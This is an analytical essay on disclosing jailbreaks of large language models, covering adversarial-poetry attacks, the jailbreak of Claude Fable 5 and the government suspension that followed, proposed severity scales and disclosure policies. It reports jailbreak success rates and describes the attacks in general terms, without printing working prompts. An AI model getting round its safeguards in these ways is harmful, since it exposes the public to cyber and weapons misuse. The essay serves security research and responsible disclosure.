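Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) published detailed results in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* but withheld the attack itself. They tested whether models would answer harmful requests written as verse. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and gave them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, the models gave a harmful answer 62% of the time, from 0% for OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then used a language model to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%.

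"Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models" leaves out the harmful poems to "maintain safety" and prints a harmless substitute about baking a cake. It names every model and gives the attack's success rate against each, along with the scoring rules. It uses open-weight models as judges so that outsiders can audit the scoring. Its account of the methods does not state whether, or when, the nine developers were told.

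The tables are detailed enough to settle some questions. For example, the authors say in the abstract that verse multiplied the success rate by up to 18, but in the introduction they say up to three. The results show that the higher figure is right for at least one model, whose success rate rose from about 3% to 55%.

The 62% average is harder to check. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that model judges tend to count too many answers as harmful, but think their own rates are probably a lower bound because they scored conservatively. Human annotators labelled 600 answers and mostly agreed with the judges. But the scoring rules also count willing engagement with a harmful request as a success, even if the answer contains nothing an attacker could use. Readers would need the full answers to know how many successes were of this kind, but the paper prints only the opening words of a few examples.

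Withholding the 20 handwritten poems also makes the larger test harder to replicate. The instructions for the model that converted the benchmark requests included five of those poems as style examples. Another team could attempt a replication with its own poems, but it could not repeat the original conversion without those five.

Authors who withhold a prompt from their paper may still see part of it published. In 2026, The Indian Express quoted a line of verse from one of the researchers' prompts. This probably did little harm, since one line is much less useful than a complete prompt, but the line will have reached more readers in a newspaper than it would have in a technical paper. The newspaper also gave the number of systems as 31, while the paper gave it as 25. The difference may reflect later tests.

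Barton-Cooper published his results in 2026, at least ten months after he began notifying developers. By then he had tested 23 models from seven companies on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. On the nine most vulnerable models, the jailbreak succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time. These figures cannot be compared with those for the poems because he used a stricter test, counting an answer as a success only if the judge gave it the highest score for being specific and helpful.

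He released the results for each model, the settings, the scoring method and redacted excerpts from harmful answers. He also named the general kinds of technique that the prompt combined, but withheld the prompt itself and any explanation of how its parts fitted together. To see which components of the prompt mattered most, he removed them one at a time, and he published those results with the components numbered instead of named. Readers can learn that removing component 1 made the jailbreak almost useless against several models, but not what component 1 was.

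Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can apply for gated access to an unredacted version. Barton-Cooper decides who gets it, and he has argued that an independent researcher should not have to make such decisions alone. He considered the limited version safe enough to publish because other researchers had already documented every technique in the prompt. He also wanted the public to know which models were still vulnerable, though he recognised that this information could direct attackers to the easiest targets.

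Sometimes the developer publishes the finding. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. OpenAI disclosed this when it launched the model on 9 July 2026. A tester with early access can warn the developer before any customer is at risk, which no outside researcher can do. The public still learns little about the jailbreaks themselves, and OpenAI's decision to launch shows that a developer may release a model after learning that testers have defeated its safeguards. (Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, after which the US government forced Anthropic to disable the model, had very different consequences.)

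### Publishing while the jailbreak still works

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the developer wants to fix the flaw. In the spring of 2026, the security company LayerX told Anthropic about a simple jailbreak that got Claude to attack computer networks. The Indian Express reported that the jailbreak still worked weeks later and described it in enough detail for readers to understand the idea.

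Anthropic may have left it open because companies use the same abilities to test their own networks, and a safeguard that stopped attackers could also stop defenders. The spokesperson quoted in the newspaper instead said that Claude has many layers of protection and that getting past one does not defeat the others. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a large number of attacks would eventually force AI companies to rethink their approach.

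If a researcher in LayerX's position had promised to stay silent until a fix, the embargo might never have ended. A fixed deadline would have ended it, but publication would then have exposed a jailbreak that still worked. Software researchers face the same choice when a vendor refuses to act. With a jailbreak, however, the developer can reasonably say that the behaviour is useful to most of the people who ask for it, and users have no patch or setting of their own to apply.

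Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts on X, has often published jailbreaks immediately. On 6 August 2025, just after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, he announced that he had jailbroken them and listed drugs, explosives, a nerve agent and malware among the results. OpenAI had opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in the same models, but Pliny went public instead of submitting his findings privately, as Dataconomy (2025) pointed out.

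Because the gpt-oss models are open-weight, an embargo offered less benefit than it would have for a hosted model. Waiting might still have protected people who used the models through a hosting company, since that company could have added a classifier.

On 24 July 2026 Pliny made the opposite choice and decided to withhold a jailbreak that he claimed was universal. The decision is notable because of his record of publishing, but it is weak evidence about the models, because nobody can verify that a jailbreak is universal without either the prompt or a large set of answers.

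Some people keep a new jailbreak private so that they can use it before developers block it, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders may not be able to tell them from researchers who withhold a jailbreak for safety, because neither group publishes the prompt. The difference is whether they have told the developer, so a researcher who withholds a jailbreak for safety has good reason to say who received it and when.

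### The cases compared

The table covers the cases with the fullest records, plus Pliny's decision of July 2026. "Not stated" means the information is missing from the finder's main public account.

| Case | Notice to developers | Time before publication | Published | Withheld | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, to hosts of the closed models | Not stated | Full method, examples and code | Nothing, by the authors' account | Not stated; authors expected the examples to stop working |
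| CERT/CC, April 2025 | Yes, to seven companies | 17 to 50 days | General description of two jailbreaks | Exact prompts | One statement; unnamed companies altered their services |
| Pliny, gpt-oss, August 2025 | No private submission | None | Public announcement of the jailbreak | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bisconti and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated in the methods | Not stated | Results for each model, scoring rules, harmless example | Harmful poems | Not stated |
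| Barton-Cooper, 2025–26 | Yes, to the developers he could reach | At least ten months | Results for each model, settings, kinds of technique | Prompt and how its parts combine | Some fixed it; others did not |
| LayerX, 2026 | Yes, to Anthropic | Weeks | General description, through the press | Not stated | Still open when reported |
| Pliny, July 2026 | Not stated | Not published | Claim of a universal jailbreak | The jailbreak | Not stated |

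Giving notice and withholding the prompt are separate decisions. Zou and colleagues told the developers and then released everything, and having given notice made them more comfortable printing working examples. Barton-Cooper also told the developers but was still withholding the prompt ten months later. Barton-Cooper could not rely on notice in the same way because some of the companies had not fixed their models.

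Both also pointed out that the techniques they used were already public, but they drew different conclusions from this. Zou and colleagues took it as a reason to publish in full, since attackers would gain little. Barton-Cooper took it as a reason to publish a general description, but he thought the finished prompt could still do harm by saving an attacker the work of combining the techniques. His view is more persuasive for a finished prompt than for a method that takes technical skill to run, although releasing the code reduces the skill needed.

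The studies most often leave out dates. Only CERT/CC reported when each company received notice, and even its record does not show which companies changed their models. Without the dates of both the notice and the fix, nobody can work out how long the fix took or whether the embargo was long enough. Researchers could add these dates at almost no risk, since an attacker can't learn how a jailbreak works from the date of an email.

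These cases show a range of practice, but not how common each choice is. Most of them are well known, and researchers who reported a jailbreak privately and never published would not appear among them. Finding out how often authors warn developers would require a count across a representative set of jailbreak papers, with papers that lack a disclosure statement counted separately, because their authors may still have warned developers.

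## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak report by imposing export controls on a model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US had used such controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common standard for judging this. Anthropic published a draft standard within weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum published its own in November.

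### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

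The government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic an export-control directive on Friday 12 June. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

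According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### Disputed and anonymous accounts

Amazon has said little about its role. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Most of what the public knows about how the report reached the White House therefore comes from anonymous sources.

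Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies also called before the shutdown. Nolan, summarising several outlets, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may have been answering a request. Neither Axios nor Nolan reports whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. If Amazon found the jailbreak after the release, Anthropic had at most three days to respond before the order, compared with CERT/CC's usual 45.

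The two sides also describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. An unnamed official told Axios the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. Both sides may be partly right if officials pressed Anthropic hard without showing it their evidence.

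The most serious allegation, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, is also the least supported. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected this, but Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

### What the Amazon report showed

Axios reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An official said the administration did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The government seems to have been worried about what the safeguards were blocking, not just the few vulnerabilities in the report.

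In its defence, Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that in tests of less capable models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, the smallest being Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit.

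If those tests were sound, Amazon's researchers obtained only what an attacker could have got elsewhere. But the tests do not show what the jailbreak would have produced against harder targets. Anthropic maintains that it would have yielded little more. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak unblocked only requests within that margin. To check this, a tester would have to try the jailbreak on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do.

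The exploit code is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. In June, Anthropic said the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, but the list of blocked activities it published after restoring the model places exploit development among the high-risk uses, well outside the margin. The company could answer that the demonstration poses little danger because Haiku 4.5 can also write it. That would be a good reason to rate the jailbreak as minor, but it would not mean that the safeguards had worked as intended.

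Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is the only outside expert quoted by name in these accounts as having read the report. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask, and the model had done what it was meant to do. Her opinion carries weight because she had seen the evidence, although she received the report from Anthropic.

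Other specialists could not test her reading, because Amazon's report was not public during the dispute. Anthropic, Axios and Nolan describe the report but do not reproduce it. Without the prompts, the code Fable 5 examined and the answers it gave, outsiders could not tell how many attempts the researchers needed or how much they steered the model, nor could they repeat the comparison with weaker models. It matters, for example, whether Anthropic gave the weaker models an entire body of code to search or pointed them towards the faulty part, which would have made the task much easier.

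The government's own technical assessment is known only secondhand. Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. But strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and this general assessment does not show whether Amazon found one.

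### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the described technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

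Anthropic does not say how many trials the 99% figure is based on or how the classifier performs when an attacker rewords the requests. If 1% of independent attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a classifier may keep blocking near-identical requests, and monitoring may catch a persistent user. The protection also depends on Anthropic being right that the answers that get through are useless.

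Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement credits CAISI only with testing the safeguards and judging them strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The Resilient Cyber article describes a similar problem, in which the system switched its writer from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when he asked it to find recent research on jailbreaks. The episode therefore left ordinary users with a lasting inconvenience, which is hard to justify if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic may have accepted this because it needed the government to lift the controls.

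### The government as a recipient of jailbreak reports

When Anthropic restored the model, it promised to cooperate more closely with the government. It will notify government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have them tested independently. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to both the model and its safeguards. It will also take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse established by President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

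These are one company's voluntary commitments, but the administration appears to expect something similar from others. An official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided it acts under a statute and on technical evidence. The company objects to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to one, and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

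Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive might also discourage developers from being open with officials about their models. A company that expects even a minor finding to lead to a shutdown has reason to play down every finding. But an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. An agreed way of grading jailbreaks would require both sides to say which part of the assessment they disputed, though it would not remove their incentives.

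### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it does not apply to the biological jailbreaks in the private bounties.

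An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the score falls.
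- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes many retries scores lower than one that works on the first or second.
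- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation, the first and third axes, concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponisation if its output impressed a professional hacker but only an expert prompter could run it.

The assessor combines the scores as follows.

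1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and record the jailbreak as CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional CJS level.
4. Raise the level if the total understates the danger, but never lower it.

Anthropic says assessors may raise a level if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or if it becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak. Because assessors can only raise the level, a developer cannot use this discretion to play down an embarrassing finding. It could still do so by giving a low initial score, particularly for capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment.

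Anthropic argued in the June dispute that weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did. If so, the capability gain was zero, and this zero rule would grade Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0 even if a foreign group had used it. The rule is sensible, since an attacker gains little from jailbreaking one model to get what another gives freely. But Anthropic wrote it after making much the same argument in its own defence, and the grade still depends on a comparison that outsiders could not repeat.

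### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging component. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to score the remaining axes.

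If the technique finds only Log4Shell, its breadth score is 0, which keeps the total low. But Log4Shell is a hidden, critical flaw in very widely used software, which is almost exactly Anthropic's example of an output that could justify raising the level. An assessor could therefore rate the jailbreak well above the level its total indicates.

In the present-day version, the jailbreak and the model's answer are the same, but Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain over existing tools is zero. The rating therefore falls to CJS-0, and the assessor does not look at the other axes.

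A rating can therefore go out of date, so it should include the date it was made. The responsible way to demonstrate a jailbreak is to use an old, patched flaw like Log4Shell, but such a demonstration shows no capability gain, even if the same technique would uncover new flaws. To get a higher score, the researcher has to show the model doing something more dangerous, or the developer has to run that test.

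### How publication changes the score

On the discoverability axis, a technique gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores 0, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may also score 0.

If a researcher reports a cyber jailbreak only to Anthropic, and Anthropic trusts her, the jailbreak can score 0 for discoverability. If she publishes the full technique before there is a fix, it gets the maximum score, and the higher total may move the jailbreak up a level. The increase is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, because attackers who could not have found the technique can now copy it.

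The same scores are less suitable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to calibrate its response, so a jailbreak reported confidentially could wait behind a published one that is no more powerful. Schneier's point about the threat of publication applies here too, because publishing would raise the score. A developer could avoid rewarding publication by ranking confidential reports as if the technique were about to become public, and using the lower score only for decisions about emergency measures.

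A reporter's silence also doesn't stop other people from finding the technique, and someone may already be secretly using an easy jailbreak. An easy technique that a trusted reporter has kept private fits the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest score. The safer reading is that silence should lower the score only when the technique is also hard to find.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

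The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers cyber jailbreaks and compares them with the tools attackers already have. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company contributed to the framework.

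The Forum groups its four ratings under severity and likelihood, and scores each from 0 to 3. The table compares the two schemes, based on Anthropic's text and Tom's Hardware's account of the Forum's scheme.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth of capability gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
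| How readily it leads to harm | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts | 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted |
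| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter's confidentiality | Heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Ordinary platform policies and security ratings apply |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum also gives capability gain more influence over the result. In a plain sum, a jailbreak rated 1 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 3 for deployment and 3 for discovery would total 8, the same as one rated 3, 3, 1 and 1, even though the second gives an attacker far more capability. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should keep a weak but well-known jailbreak from ranking beside a powerful one.

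The important difference for disclosure is in the lowest discovery score. Tom's Hardware describes that score only by the resources an attacker would need and does not mention the reporter's silence. On that description, keeping an easy jailbreak confidential does not make it look less urgent. Publication can still raise the rating, because the top score goes to a technique that anyone can look up and use.

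Neither scheme takes much account of where a company has deployed the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. It cites experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. Organisations long used CVSS to set repair deadlines, even though its base scores do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Microsoft, a member of the Forum, similarly says that people should judge incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone, according to Business Standard.

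Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale that others use to judge their models. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project, but his objection applies to the Forum as much as to Anthropic, since the Forum's members are the developers. Moving the work to the Forum does reduce the risk that every company will grade jailbreaks differently. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

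## Three views on what should be published

Most people who write about jailbreak disclosure agree that the affected developers should hear about a finding before the public does, but they disagree about what to publish afterwards and when. Some favour open release, which means publishing the prompts and code with the paper. Others favour timed release, a form of coordinated disclosure with a fixed embargo, after which the researcher publishes whether or not a fix exists. Supporters of restricted release would publish the finding but withhold working prompts and code from the general public indefinitely.

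### Open release

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for open release in *JailbreakBench*. They built a public library of jailbreak attacks and defences because, they argued, other researchers could not reproduce much of the work in the field. Authors withheld their prompts, used private code or tested models that the developers kept changing, and they calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways. Websites where people shared handwritten jailbreaks had also gone offline.

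For each attack, the library holds the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the settings and the number of queries, so another team can test a new defence against exactly the same attack. Chao and colleagues used stored prompts to test defences against a popular handwritten jailbreak that succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open-weight model. One defence left the rate at 90%, while another cut it to 1%. They warned that this is an easy test, because a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Even so, a second team would need the stored prompts to make the same comparison on equal terms.

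Chao and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that publication would do more good than harm:

1. Attackers already have the means. The code for most jailbreak attacks is public, so malicious users can produce prompts of their own.
2. The answers add little. Models learn from the web, so a search engine will turn up most of what the library's test requests elicit.
3. Defenders gain something they can use. Developers can train models on the published prompts to make them more resistant.

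The third reason still has supporters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same library, acknowledges that researchers have hesitated to release such material and again recommends it as a starting set for training.

Another argument for open release is that a private report informs only the people who receive it. Longpre and Appel point out that companies build general-purpose models into prominent products, often without the public's knowledge, which makes it hard to list everyone who could use a report. They favour a delay before publication rather than open release, but only publication reaches a company the researcher didn't think to tell. It also warns customers who are about to build a service on a vulnerable model, so they can choose a different model or add their own filter.

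The obvious objection to open release is that it gives a working attack to people who could not have made one. Chao and colleagues would reply that such people could already run someone else's code and would learn little new from the model's answers. They also shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before going public. Supporters of open release can therefore give notice, but they do not make publication depend on a fix or a set waiting period.

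This answer is persuasive for what Chao and colleagues published, because their 100 test requests cover ordinary misuse, such as phishing emails, and they tested models from 2024 or earlier. It is less persuasive for a model that can do things a search engine cannot, which was the government's stated worry about Claude Fable 5. Mild test requests also don't make a universal jailbreak safe to publish, since a reader can replace the phishing email with a request about a pathogen.

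The first reason also becomes easier to invoke each time a team acts on it, because releasing code on the grounds that attackers already have some adds to the supply that the next team can cite. The third reason is limited because the leading companies already had the prompts, so publication mainly gave an extra benefit to smaller developers and academics. That benefit was still real, since several research teams were using parts of the library within two months, and Chao and colleagues counted Google's Gemini 1.5 report among the work that used it.

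### Timed release

Supporters of timed release accept that a working prompt can do harm, but they doubt that developers will hurry if they have unlimited time. Their case depends on four premises:

- A developer that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave maintain.
- A publication date that the developer does not control gives it a reason to do so promptly.
- The wait is short enough that few attackers will find the same jailbreak in the meantime.
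- After the wait, the public gains more from knowing about the flaw than attackers do.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI systems, adopted a detailed version of this approach in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides the flaws its staff find into two classes.

A flaw belongs to the first class, security vulnerabilities, if it meets three conditions. People must widely agree that it is undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, with meaningful help from the model. There must also be a specific and feasible technical fix. The class includes conventional software flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, including universal jailbreaks and those that unblock serious cyber or biological misuse.

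Most other problems with a model's conduct count as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these before publishing. Its staff consider whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it before publication, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, Transluce might immediately publish a finding that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from it, while a parent could use it to choose a different chatbot.

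When Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally notifies the developer first and then tells the public within 60 days. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If it thinks the flaw affects other systems, it may also send the details to their developers and to the companies that host them.

Universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under this scheme. Transluce names them as security vulnerabilities, but the third condition for that class is that the flaw has a specific fix, and jailbreaks often have none. If the condition were applied strictly, the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix would count as behavioural flaws, and the 60-day limit would not apply to them. Transluce probably intends its named example to override the condition, but a developer that wanted more time could argue that a jailbreak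 of its model does not meet it.

Transluce also allows itself five exceptions.

- **Dangerous information.** It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specifics that help someone produce biological or chemical weapons. It considers this especially relevant to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may give the developer more detail than it gives the public.
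- **Evaluation integrity.** It tries to provide examples that others can reproduce, but may keep back some of the attack prompts. A developer that had every prompt could block those and nothing else, and Transluce would have no unseen ones left for checking the fix.
- **Uncooperative developers.** It may skip advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
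- **Binding agreements.** If Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement in exchange for privileged access, it may be unable to follow its usual practice.
- **Privacy.** It may redact sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to offer researchers protection, but using it also puts the company's customers at risk, because they become exposed on the day the developer first hears of the flaw. The exception could also apply widely, since several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Transluce does not have to use it, and doing so would seldom be wise for a universal jailbreak.

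The exception for dangerous information has no time limit, so for the most serious jailbreaks, Transluce may publish the finding within 60 days but never publish the prompt.

### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. An evaluator could apparently set a different deadline from Transluce's and still comply, as long as it published the deadline and kept to it.

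The standard has some early users. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, cites adoption by Transluce, by METR, which measures what AI models can do, and by SecureBio, which tests them for biological risks. SecureBio describes its own principles as an expansion of AEF-1. Not all of these endorsements are independent. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to the standard, and Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the Forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

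Bak-Coleman (2026) severely criticizes the standard's rules on conflicts of interest in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. For example, the checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company under test, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. He cites an assessment of Anthropic for which the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed these talks in its notes on the assessment, where he learned of them. He also argues that the standard cannot prevent evaluators from softening a report in the hope that a company will invite them back.

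His criticism concerns the independence of evaluators rather than the timing of disclosure, but Transluce's 60-day limit depends on that independence. Transluce and the developer can extend the wait by mutual agreement, and Transluce decides what counts as a good-faith effort. An evaluator that wanted future access, or whose staff wanted jobs, would find it easy to keep agreeing to extensions. One remedy would be to publish the date and reason for each extension, so that outsiders could see which developers regularly received them.

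### A clearinghouse to run the embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks so that such decisions are not left to each researcher or evaluator. It would have four functions.

1. **Taking in reports.** The clearinghouse would accept reports from users and researchers throughout the year, check who they were, and bind them to a confidentiality agreement narrower than those in today's bounties.
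2. **Grading them.** Its staff would apply one severity scale, written with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to confirm that the model's answers were as dangerous as they looked.
3. **Coordinating the fix.** It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allowed a reasonable period for repairs. It could also host shared data that developers would use to train their classifiers.
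4. **Rewarding and reporting.** After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund that developers financed. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

The payments are partly a safety measure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall Anthropic warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid outlet for a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on the black market.

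Longpre and Appel proposed a similar body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, in 2025. Its staff would handle all kinds of AI flaws and send reports to data suppliers, app makers and model-hosting services as well as developers. They would also set the embargo length for sensitive flaws and help negotiate extensions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave specify only a "limited embargo", though they refer approvingly to an older norm of a few months.

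A clearinghouse would help a researcher who has contacts at only one developer reach the others. It would also provide the dates that most published studies omit. But developers would finance the rewards and help write the severity scale, so the clearinghouse would need protection from them, particularly when it refused an extension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers who grade submissions themselves to offer an appeal to an independent expert, but do not describe an equivalent appeal against the clearinghouse.

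Their proposal is less open than the comparison with software disclosure suggests. The confidentiality agreement would cover full prompts even after the embargo. The clearinghouse would therefore use timed release for findings and restricted release for full prompts.

The main objection to timed release is that the deadline may arrive before the fix, leaving users exposed to a live attack. Transluce addresses this by allowing extensions for developers who are trying to fix the problem and exempting details that are too dangerous to release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add that indefinite silence is also risky, because frustrated researchers publish anyway. They cite an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they present the case as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break their promises. This risk is a good reason to give researchers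 a date on which they can speak, but it does not show that they need to publish the prompt itself on that date.

### Restricted release

Supporters of restricted release start from that last point. Barton-Cooper's own paper, with its detailed results and gated prompt, is an example. The premises of this view are as follows:

- Using a finished prompt takes almost no skill, so publishing one helps even the least capable attackers.
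- Fixes are partial, and old copies of open-weight models never receive them, so the danger does not end when the embargo does.
- A successful biological or chemical attack would do harm that no later repair could undo.
- Most readers can learn what they need from the results, and a few vetted people can check the rest.

Developers also have their own reasons, such as protecting their test questions and classifiers. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the bounty agreements address the serious risk that someone will use a jailbreak before the company has time to fix it. But the agreements also cover the finding, so a developer that enforces them in full asks for more secrecy than restricted release requires.

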